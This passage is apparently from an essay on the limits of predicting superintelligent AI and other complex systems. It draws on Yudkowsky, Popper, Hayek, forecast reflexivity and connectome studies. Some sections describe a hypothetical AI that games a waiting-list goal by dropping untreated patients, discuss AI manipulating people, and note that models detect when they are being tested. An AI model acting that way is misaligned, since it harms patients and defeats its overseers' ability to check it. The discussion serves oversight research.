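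Step 2 is sound if the predictions arrive in time, but step 3 is weaker. A reader of Arbital objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get every move right, although it would take impractically long. They would produce these moves without having Deep Blue's skill at choosing them in the time a game allows. Similarly, a developer can find out what an AI model will answer by running a second copy with the same input and random choices. The proof therefore works only for people who predict what the system will do without running it.

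A smarter agent is also not necessarily better at every task. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. He adds that the board is part of a larger world, so a machine that could contact a bystander and pay him to punch its opponent would have options outside the game.

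Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than random guesses, but he concludes that unpredictability will forever make it impossible for AI to be 100% safe. This does not follow from his proof, because to know that a system is safe, people need to know a limit on its actions, not every action it will take. As Yudkowsky notes, a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but she knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. The proof does not address whether anyone can establish such limits for a superintelligence.

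*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* makes the word "smart" more specific by arguing that an intelligent agent needs a good model of its surroundings, and that a more intelligent agent has a better one. To predict everything the agent does, a forecaster would have to reproduce that better model with a worse one, which is a contradiction. This version of the argument doesn't define intelligence as the ability to match another agent's moves, but it has the same limit, because a forecaster with a worse model overall may still know enough to predict a particular action. For example, a patient with no medical training can predict that a surgeon will wash her hands.

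### Predicting from goals

If you know what a capable agent is trying to achieve, you can often predict the result without predicting the steps. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines visiting an unfamiliar city, where a friend drives him to the airport. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that the car will reach the airport. He needs to know only that his friend wants to get him there, knows the city and can drive.

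Yudkowsky found this remarkable, but one of his readers replied that every control system works this way. If you set a thermostat to 20 °C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the system keeps correcting for disturbances. The comparison also shows that you can make such a prediction only if you know the target and the system is strong enough to reach it.

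Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal themselves, but a modern AI system acquires its goal through training, and that goal may differ from the one its developers intended. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment* concludes that people have to know a system's goal more exactly as the system becomes more capable, because a more capable system will pursue a slightly wrong goal further. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to shorten its waiting list. A weak system might suggest extra appointments, while a much stronger one might find ways to remove patients from the list without treating them. A forecaster who knew only that the list would get shorter would be right in both cases, but wouldn't know whether the patients would be treated.

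People may be able to predict something about an agent even without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine that contains metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Energy and materials are useful for so many goals that agents with very different aims may all try to get them, an idea known as instrumental convergence. This idea gives some support to Bostrom's forecast about expansion into space, but it describes a general tendency, which is not enough to predict what a particular agent will do next.

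### Dangers that nobody can describe

Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue well either for or against the view that superintelligence could destroy humanity. The most convincing argument for the danger would be a detailed account of how it could happen, but publishing a workable one would itself be dangerous. A convincing warning may also lead people to prevent the disaster, as in his example of the burning atmosphere. And if people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, by definition it did not take superhuman intelligence to find.

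The third paradox means that any list of detailed scenarios will leave out the dangers that only a superintelligence could discover. An AI investor complained to Nielsen that pessimists never describe convincingly how things will go wrong. Their vagueness is not evidence for or against the danger, since people would be equally vague whether or not it existed. The paradox also applies only to discovering a dangerous plan. People might be able to write down a plan that takes more speed or skill than they have, so that only a superhuman system could carry it out.

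### When checking is easier than foreseeing

People can sometimes verify a result they could not have found. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem open for decades, was false. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

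The conjecture is about rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches or squeezes space near each point. If it is never zero, points that lie close enough together always have different results. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points at all can have the same result, and another rule of the same kind will undo the first. The counterexample turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three:

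- A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

If *x* and *y* are 0 and *z* is −1/4, the result is clearly (−1/4, 0, 0). Now try *x* = 1, *y* = −3/2 and *z* = 13/2. Both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so

- A = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- B = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The rule gives the same result for two different points, so no other rule can undo it. Checking that the determinant is the same everywhere takes a little longer but needs only routine algebra, which gives −2 at every point. Ramos and colleagues also verified the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, in work dated the day of the announcement. The conjecture remains open for rules with two numbers.

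Finding the formula was much harder. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that a typical polynomial of this degree in three variables has 120 coefficients to choose, while about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to be zero. He concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find such a formula. Mathematicians did not explain why the formula works until after it had been found. One can build it from the multiplication of a linear expression by a quadratic one. The product usually has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear expression, so three different starting points lead to the same product. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step.

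People could be sure that this formula was correct without foreseeing it or knowing how the AI found it. They could therefore supervise a superhuman system to some extent by accepting only proposals that they can check. But the conjecture suits this approach unusually well, because it has an exact definition of success and a single counterexample can refute it. A claim that a new drug or law will never do serious harm covers everything that might follow from the drug or law, and no short calculation can settle that.

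In other cases people cannot recognise a good proposal even when shown it. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a proposal to bring in cold river water, but not the sketch, because they would not know the physical facts that make an air conditioner work. He calls an agent strongly cognitively uncontainable if it can use facts we do not know to form plans that we could not recognise in advance as successful.

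The householders could still test the machine by building it and feeling the cold air. This kind of test works when the effects appear quickly and people can stop if something goes wrong. It fails when harm takes decades to appear or cannot be undone, because people learn the result too late to decide against the action.

### Whether a superhuman AI could predict emergent phenomena

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos would limit what a superhuman AI could predict, even if it had unlimited cognitive ability, because it would still have to obey the laws of physics. Their research organisation, AI Impacts, has worked out the limit for a pinball machine, in which uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks. Twelve collisions multiply it by 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, which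 turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, so no intelligence can predict its path for more than about twelve bounces.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares pinball with tic-tac-toe and chess. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do better. In chess, machines have far surpassed people. In pinball, neither people nor machines can predict the ball many bounces ahead, but a machine could still win by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

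Critics made the same point when *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* appeared on the forum LessWrong. One wrote that intelligence is for steering events towards intended results, not only for predicting them. People cannot predict the weather a month ahead, but they build houses that withstand whatever weather comes. Another critic argued that chaos helps an agent steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect. Others replied that the agent would have to keep intervening, and that people pursuing their own aims could correct for its pushes. Chaos is therefore a strong objection to a plan that depends on one remark setting off a long and exact chain of events, but a much weaker one to a plan that the agent can adjust as it goes.

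AI Impacts applies the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and errors in a simulation of them typically grow large in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would soon behave differently from the original, so a superintelligence could not choose its words by testing them on an exact simulation of its listener. AI Impacts infers that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers fear. But Heninger and Johnson say nobody yet knows how far chaos affects the behaviour of a whole brain. One critic also objected that people already manipulate one another quite well without simulating anyone's neurons.

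The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that, because long-range prediction is difficult, high intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and long-term goals depend more on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts answers that finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult, and that leaders may owe their positions to other qualities, such as charisma. It doubts that people with limited AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because many things that people predict badly do not seem inherently unpredictable.

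A superintelligence may be able to predict some emergent laws that people cannot. Predicting where a pinball will go requires an exact measurement of its position, but discovering a general law may require only an accurate theory and enough thought. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. He regards it as a new phenomenon that was implicit in existing ideas about computation before people thought of it. He expects a superintelligence to discover many more such phenomena in existing theories, though he says he cannot be sure. If he is right, such a system could foresee some kinds of emergent behaviour that would surprise its makers, even if it could not predict where a pinball will be after twenty bounces.

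An AI would also have trouble predicting an agent more capable than itself. Arbital points out that an AI designing a smarter successor must decide whether to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

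## Arguments from social theory about knowledge and published forecasts

For almost a century, some economists and sociologists have argued that certain social outcomes are impossible to know beforehand, even though the people they study are rarely more capable than they are. Their arguments concern what people know, who knows it, and what happens when a forecaster tells them something new.

### Merton's five sources of unintended results

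In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", in which he gave five reasons why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody intended.

Ignorance is one cause of unforeseen consequences. During the cholera epidemic of 1848–49, London's authorities flushed the sewers into the Thames because they believed that foul air caused disease. They did not know that cholera spreads through water, and many Londoners drank from the river. Another cause is error, especially the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. A shop that doubles its sales with a discount may repeat the discount every month, until customers learn to wait for the next one before buying.

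Merton called a third source the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want one result so much that they ignore the others. A government at war may print money to pay its soldiers and give no thought to the inflation that follows. People may also feel bound to act on basic values whatever the consequences. In an example Merton took from the sociologist Max Weber, Protestants who worked hard and spent little out of religious duty grew rich, and their wealth then weakened the austerity that had produced it.

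Publishing a prediction can change the outcome. Marx forecast that wealth would become concentrated among fewer people while workers grew poorer. Merton argued that by spreading this prediction, socialists encouraged workers to organise and bargain together, which slowed the changes Marx had predicted.

Error, immediate interest and basic values explain why people fail to foresee the results of their actions, though a calm observer with the same facts might have foreseen them. Ignorance and published predictions are more serious obstacles because they can stop even that observer from foreseeing the results. People can often remedy ignorance by learning more, but Merton noted that this takes time and effort, and that they frequently have to act first.

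### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no amount of effort can remove one kind of ignorance. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have refuted every theory that predicts the course of history from laws or trends. He called such theories historicism, and Marx's was a main target. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's summary of the argument, which has five steps:

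1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicists are pursuing an aim that they cannot achieve.

McDonough supports the first step with the discovery of antibiotics, which had a huge and unforeseen effect on history. He illustrates the third with Thomas Malthus, who compared population growth with the supply of resources and predicted mass starvation. Malthus did not know what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births.

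Most of the dispute is about the second step. Popper thought it convincing in itself, because people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of someone in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work. In that case, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery.

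Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it. Similarly, a teacher would be right to tell students that they cannot know answers they do not know, but this would not show that the exam contains any questions they cannot answer. The article accepts that people in the past failed to anticipate a great many discoveries, and expects this to continue. The step can therefore still be defended as a generalisation from experience, though not as a truth of logic.

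People can also foresee that a discovery will come without knowing its details. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television although they had no idea how to build it. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the moon by the end of the decade, when engineers did not yet know how to do much of what this would require. They reached the goal in 1969.

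Popper gave a more formal proof in his book *The Open Universe* (1982). He argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, if a machine worked out today the result it was going to reach tomorrow, it would already have reached that result today. The biologist John Maynard Smith accepted this point in his review of the book for the *London Review of Books*. Popper held that the proof also covers a group of predictors who influence one another, and that no society can therefore predict its own future knowledge. The proof does not cover an outsider who works faster than the group, but human society has no such outsider.

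In the same preface, Popper accepted that economists can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He said he had ruled out prediction only where the growth of knowledge may affect the outcome. Some outcomes depend very little on new knowledge. For example, the number of 40-year-olds in a country twenty years from now depends mostly on how many 20-year-olds live there today. An article in Mises Wire points out that someone who cannot know all the important events of the future might still know one of them. A Marxist could accept Popper's argument and still claim to know that capitalism will end, although she would have to show that no discovery could prevent it.

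### Hayek on facts that nobody can collect

Popper was concerned with knowledge that nobody has yet, while Friedrich Hayek was more concerned with knowledge that people already have but no single person could ever gather. His Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), explains that the price of a good depends on particular facts spread among everyone who takes part in the market. A baker knows how much flour she has left, a farmer knows the state of his field, and a customer knows that he is about to move away. Each of them acts on what they know, and together they move the price of bread. An economist would need all these facts to calculate that price beforehand.

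Hayek noted that this idea was old. Sixteenth-century Spanish scholars had written that the "mathematical price" of a good depended on so many circumstances that only God could know it.

A small example shows what an economist can still predict. Suppose buyers want *a* − *bP* loaves when the price is *P*, and bakers offer *c* + *dP*, where *b* and *d* are positive. The two amounts are equal when

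P = (a − c) / (b + d)

If *a* = 100, *b* = 2, *c* = 10 and *d* = 1, the price is 90/3, or 30. Without these four numbers, nobody can calculate the price. But the formula shows that if demand grows, raising *a* and changing nothing else, the price will rise, because *b* + *d* is positive. This is what Hayek meant by a pattern prediction. He valued algebra in economics because it can describe the general character of a pattern even when the numbers are missing.

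Friedrich Hayek used a distinction from the mathematician Warren Weaver to explain why economists cannot simply use averages, as physicists do for the air in a room. In "unorganized complexity", it is enough to know how often the parts have various properties. In "organized complexity", the result also depends on how the parts connect to one another. Two towns may have the same number of bakers, farmers and customers, but if every baker in one of them buys from the same mill, a fire at the mill will leave that town without bread.

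Hayek gave the example of a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result. Spectators do not know these facts, so they cannot predict who will win. But if they know the rules of various games, they soon recognise which one is being played and can say what kinds of action to expect.

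Fiori (2009) criticises Hayek in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge* for measuring complexity mainly by the number of variables, even though the connections between the parts explain emergent properties. Very simple structures can also have many variables. The R-pentomino in the Game of Life further supports this criticism, because it starts with only five live cells, yet people had to run it to learn its fate even though no facts were missing. Hayek thought that a modern computer could easily produce the prediction once economists had all the facts, which is too optimistic for some systems.

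### Classifiers and brains

Hayek also gave a more abstract reason why people can explain some things only in outline. It comes from his psychology book *The Sensory Order* (1952), which describes the mind as a system that classifies. According to *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind*, he thought that people understand each new sensation by linking it to earlier ones. What they perceive therefore depends on everything they have experienced before, and no two people classify the world in exactly the same way. People also revise their classifications. For example, someone might notice that swapping the first two words of "John has called" makes it a question, then find that the same swap turns "The big house is cheap" into nonsense.

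Hayek argued that any system that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies. For example, a machine that sorts objects by ten yes-or-no features needs parts to detect those features and a different response for each of the 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations. Hayek thought that explaining something in full detail requires a model that can tell apart all its possible states in this way. A brain would therefore have to be more complex than itself to explain itself fully, which is impossible. For the same reason, it could not fully explain another brain of equal complexity, though it could still understand the general principles on which brains work.

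The argument about classifiers concerns what a single brain can hold. A thousand scientists with computers can build a model that none of them could hold in mind alone. A complete description of a system can also be much shorter than a list of everything the system might do. For example, some programs print their own full text, but that text does not contain the program's state at every later moment. Likewise, a map of all the connections in a brain leaves out what each cell is doing at a given time. *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind* attributes to Hayek the claim that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind. The argument about classifiers does not establish a claim that strong, because it allows for a machine more complex than a brain.

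### Missing data and incomplete theory

Hayek usually wrote as if economists had a sound theory and lacked only the data. The philosopher Scott Scheall, in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, distinguishes this data problem from a theory problem, in which the theory leaves out something that matters. In the bread example, an economist who does not know *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* has a data problem. If customers who see the price rising expect it to rise further and buy extra loaves to freeze, the economist has a theory problem. The formula leaves out their expectations, so it may give the wrong price even if all four numbers are exact.

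Scheall describes how informative a prediction is by its "degree", which runs from 0 to 1. A prediction of degree 1 rules out every possible event except one, and a prediction of degree 0 rules out nothing. A complete theory without data gives a pattern prediction, whose degree is between 0 and 1. If the theory also lacks some variables, it predicts only part of the pattern, and if it lacks too many, it predicts nothing.

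We have no general way to judge whether a complete theory with no data is more informative than an incomplete theory with good data. A scientist who knows a few important variables may also predict better than one who knows many minor ones. Scheall adds that a scientist has to know how the variables connect and how far they can change before the pattern breaks down. Those limits are especially hard to know for a new kind of society or machine, because nobody has yet seen its pattern break down.

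### Whether anyone can refute a pattern prediction

A forecast of only a general pattern may be hard to prove wrong. Popper preferred theories that are easy to test. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, a commentary on Hayek's 1964 essay, gives Popper's example of a planet's orbit. It is better to start with the theory that the orbit is a circle than the theory that it is an ellipse, because astronomers need fewer measurements to refute the first. Hayek thought that scientists who study complex systems often have to accept theories that are harder to refute. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science*, he called this "undoubtedly a drawback", but added that making such theories more precise may be a waste of effort.

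But he insisted that observations can refute pattern predictions. Scheall agrees, since any prediction of a degree above 0 rules out something. If demand for bread grows and nothing else changes, the prediction that its price will rise is wrong if the price falls. Its defender can always reply that something else must have changed, but Scheall notes that scientists in every field can protect a theory this way. When Europeans found black swans in Australia, someone determined to believe that all swans are white could have claimed that the climate had confused the birdwatchers.

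The difficulty is greater in economics, because something else has nearly always changed too. Hayek believed that unemployment results from distorted prices and wages. He said it would count against his theory if wages rose generally while the money supply stayed constant and unemployment did not follow. Governments rarely hold the money supply constant, so economists rarely get to make this test. Hayek also forecast that substantial unemployment would return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. In the United States, unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982, after the central bank had acted to bring inflation down. But economists who rejected his theory also expected unemployment to rise when people and firms spent less, so his successful forecast did not show which side was right.

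Forecasters can predict some patterns more exactly. The commentary on Hayek's essay points out that scientists can calculate the conditions under which orderly behaviour becomes chaotic, then check the calculation with ordinary measurements.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Merton returned to reflexive predictions in a 1948 essay. He observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not influence its orbit, but a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers who believe the rumour withdraw their money.

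In McDonough's version of this argument, capitalists could read Marx, learn what was wrong with capitalism and change their practices in time to prevent a revolution, whereas Merton gave the credit to organised workers. Both explanations are plausible, but neither author measured how much Marx's forecast contributed, and wages might have risen for other reasons.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasts were impossible in principle. If a forecaster publishes a prediction, people's reactions make it false. If she corrects the prediction to allow for their reactions, they react to that too, and the corrections never end. He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing his enemy Moriarty on a train to Dover and deciding whether to get off early, at Canterbury. If Holmes expects Moriarty to wait at Dover, he should get off at Canterbury, but Moriarty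 may foresee this, and Holmes may foresee that Moriarty will.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 that the corrections need not go on forever. Suppose a pollster publishes a prediction that a candidate will get a share *p* of the vote. A fifth of the voters will support the candidate regardless, and the higher the published figure, the more others will join them, so the actual share is 0.2 + 0.5*p*.

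| Published forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 |

The pollster solves *p* = 0.2 + 0.5*p* to get a forecast of 0.4, which comes true even though everyone has read it.

Grunberg and Modigliani showed that, in a wide range of cases, there is a forecast that will still be correct after it is published and people react to it. For example, a candidate's share of the vote must lie between 0 and 1. If the forecast is 0, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 1, the result cannot be higher. If the result also changes without jumps as the forecast changes, then the forecast and the result must be equal at some point from 0 to 1. The argument assumes that the pollster could have predicted the vote correctly in private and knows how people will react to her figure.

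A pollster who does not know this can sometimes learn it by publishing each result as her next forecast. If she starts with 0.9, the results are 0.65, 0.525 and 0.4625, and they keep moving towards 0.4. The method would fail if the result were 1 − *p*. Starting from 0.8, her forecasts would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 and never reach 0.5, the only forecast that would come true.

In other cases, more than one forecast can come true. If customers expect a run on their bank, they all withdraw their money and cause one, but they leave it there if they expect no withdrawals. A forecaster they trust could therefore bring about either outcome by predicting it.

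### The El Farol bar

In 1994, the economist W. Brian Arthur described a case in which any public forecast will be wrong if everyone believes it. Each Thursday, 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 come and otherwise would rather stay at home. Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast of the attendance and everyone believes it. If the forecast is below 60, all 100 go, and if it is 60 or more, nobody goes.

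Grunberg and Modigliani's argument fails here because attendance does not change smoothly with the forecast. Attendance at the bar jumps from 100 to 0 when the forecast rises from 59 to 60, and it never equals the forecast. The jump occurs because everyone has the same limit on how much of a crowd they will tolerate. If people's limits differed so that each extra person in the forecast kept one more at home, attendance would be 100 minus the forecast, and a forecast of 50 would come true.

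Arthur also simulated the bar on a computer, without a newspaper. Each simulated person had several simple rules for guessing the attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and used whichever rule had recently worked best. Attendance varied from week to week, but its average settled at about 60. Someone could have predicted this average without being able to predict the attendance on a given Thursday.

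Chance can also make a forecast stable. If each person went with a probability of 60%, attendance would be between 50 and 70 on about 97% of Thursdays. Morgenstern later accepted a solution of this kind for Holmes and Moriarty. In their 1944 book on game theory, he and von Neumann assigned numbers to the possible outcomes and calculated that Moriarty should go to Dover, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury, each with a probability of 60%. Each could know the other's probabilities, though not what he would actually do, and still gain nothing by changing his own probabilities.

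A government can change behaviour in a similar way when it acts on a forecast. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the practice of using people's behaviour under an old policy to predict the effects of a new one. Past data might show, for example, that unemployment was low when inflation was high. If a government then raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect higher prices, so they ask for higher wages and charge more, and the extra jobs may disappear. The old relationship may still hold while the policy stays the same. To predict the effects of a new policy, Lucas wanted economists to start from what people want and can do, which he expected to change less.

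### A society of AI agents

Popper meant his proof to apply to calculating machines as well as to people. A society of AI agents doing research therefore could not predict its own discoveries. Only an outsider who could simulate the whole society faster than it runs could predict them.

Hayek's argument about scattered facts is weaker for AI agents than for people. A company that runs a thousand agents on its own computers can record every message, stop the agents at any moment and restart them from the same point, which no economist can do with people. The facts become scattered again if the agents belong to rival companies and act for customers whose plans nobody has recorded. The limit described in his argument about classifiers would still apply to an AI that had to keep a fully detailed model of many others as complex as itself, though it could supervise them by looking for general patterns.

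Forecasts can change what AI agents do if the agents read them. Arthur's simulation suggests this, since the bar-goers in it were all software. Public forecasts might be harder to get right for a society of AI agents than for a human one. People's tastes differ, so their combined reaction tends to change gradually as a forecast changes, whereas thousands of copies of one model with the same instructions might all switch decisions at the same forecast figure. Operators could reduce this problem by giving the copies different instructions or making some of their choices random.

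Lucas's criticism applies to any agent that can detect a change in the rules and adjust, and some models already detect when people are testing them. It does not apply to a program that never learns and receives no information about the rules, because such a program responds to the same input in the same way under any policy.

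## What a full list of parts reveals about chips, brains and neural networks

Hayek thought a computer could do the rest once it had all the facts. Nobody can test this on an economy, but researchers now have complete or nearly complete lists of the parts and connections of a computer chip, the nervous systems of a worm and a fly, and artificial neural networks.

### A chip studied as if it were a brain

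*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. A program can use this map to simulate the chip well enough to run the original games, and can record the state of every transistor as it does so.

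Engineers know how this chip works at every level, so Jonas and Kording could check their conclusions. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes a number in one of its registers, which are small internal stores, or exchanges data with the outside. Its arithmetic circuit is made of adders, the adders are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A successful analysis would have recovered something like this description.

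Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by seeing what an animal can no longer do after an injury to it. Jonas and Kording injured the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall still drew their first picture. All three games failed for 1,560 transistors, two failed for 200, and only one failed for 186. The rest made no difference. One of those 186 might help an adder to carry a 1 into the next column. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry before its first picture, only Donkey Kong will fail, and someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the transistor is specific to that game.

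The other methods also found patterns that revealed little about the design:

| Method | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is one physical type, connected in different ways |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few respond strongly to brightness | The examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
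| Compare 64 transistors with one another | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination overall | The interactions are very simple, yet brain recordings look similar |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether past activity in one region helps to forecast another | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic, on the other registers | The accumulator does influence them |
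| Reduce all the activity to six underlying signals | Some signals follow the chip's clock and its switches between reading and writing | Both are real, but they don't explain how the chip computes |

Jonas and Kording could still predict the chip's behavior by simulating it. Their program ran about a thousand clock cycles a second, while the real chip runs more than a million, so one second of a game took roughly twenty minutes to simulate. They got the right picture on the screen, but no explanation of how the chip produced it.

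Jonas and Kording accept the objection that a brain is not a processor, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. Neurons are slower than transistors, work in parallel, vary their signals continuously and often have thousands of inputs, and evolution produced them without a plan. The chip has one kind of switch, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment.

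A better objection is that starting a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so researchers learn little about any one of them by damaging the chip. Jonas and Kording agree that such damage would be far more informative if they could control exactly which instruction the chip was carrying out, and that someone who already knew that chips contain adders could look for one. Their study therefore shows that some popular methods fail even with unlimited data, but it doesn't rule out understanding a chip from its parts, as engineers already do.

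### The worm's 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons in its usual form, the hermaphrodite. In 1986 the biologist John White and his colleagues published a map of their connections, called a connectome, which they had traced through electron-microscope images of very thin slices of the worm. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) points out that this map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly, and that wiring alone may not be enough to understand a nervous system. A 2019 review, *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, still concluded that the physical connections could not predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

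Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They genetically altered worms so that light would activate a chosen neuron and active neurons would glow. In 113 animals, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and 6% of the measured pairs passed a strict test for a reliable signal from one neuron to the other.

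They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. Pairs with a large simulated response did tend to respond more strongly in the living worm, but the overall agreement was poor. A common measure of agreement is R², the share of the differences between cases that a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

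A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so it was less accurate than that guess.

One reason is that a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong a connection is, or even whether it excites or inhibits. A worm neuron called AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY with another. This can't be the whole explanation, because agreement remained poor even when Randi and colleagues chose the strengths and signs of the mapped connections to fit their measurements.

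Another reason is that neurons release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch. In mutant worms that largely lack this kind of signalling, the wiring diagram gave somewhat better but still poor predictions. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) provides a draft map of one very densely connected part of this "wireless" network. In living worms, the same stimulus to the same neuron may also produce a response on one occasion and none on the next.

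Researchers have had more success with parts of the system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a simulation of a core group of neurons that control movement. Left alone, the simulation settles into a state that favours crawling forwards, a bias that other researchers had also found. Simulations of larger groups based on wiring alone are still inaccurate. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) uses such a simulation to find groups of neurons that become active in sync, but these groups differ from those in the atlas of Randi and colleagues. This may be partly because the two studies do not cover exactly the same neurons, but the simulation also leaves out the drifting chemicals.

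### Two models of the fly brain

The fruit fly's brain has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm has, yet simulations based on its connectome have made better predictions. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons with the same simple rule for each. If *u* is a neuron's voltage above its resting level, *g* is the input it is receiving, both in millivolts, and time is in milliseconds, then

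du/dt = (g − u) / 20 and dg/dt = −g / 5

When a neighbour fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse, or contact point, between the two cells if the neighbour is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. When *u* reaches 7 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. With these numbers, a single impulse can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses, so most neurons need several impulses close together. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275 and took the other numbers from earlier research.

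A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, that neuron fired in one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The simulation predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. So did 4 of the other 95. The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%, so it is more impressive that the simulation identified 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct, or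 84% without this experiment.

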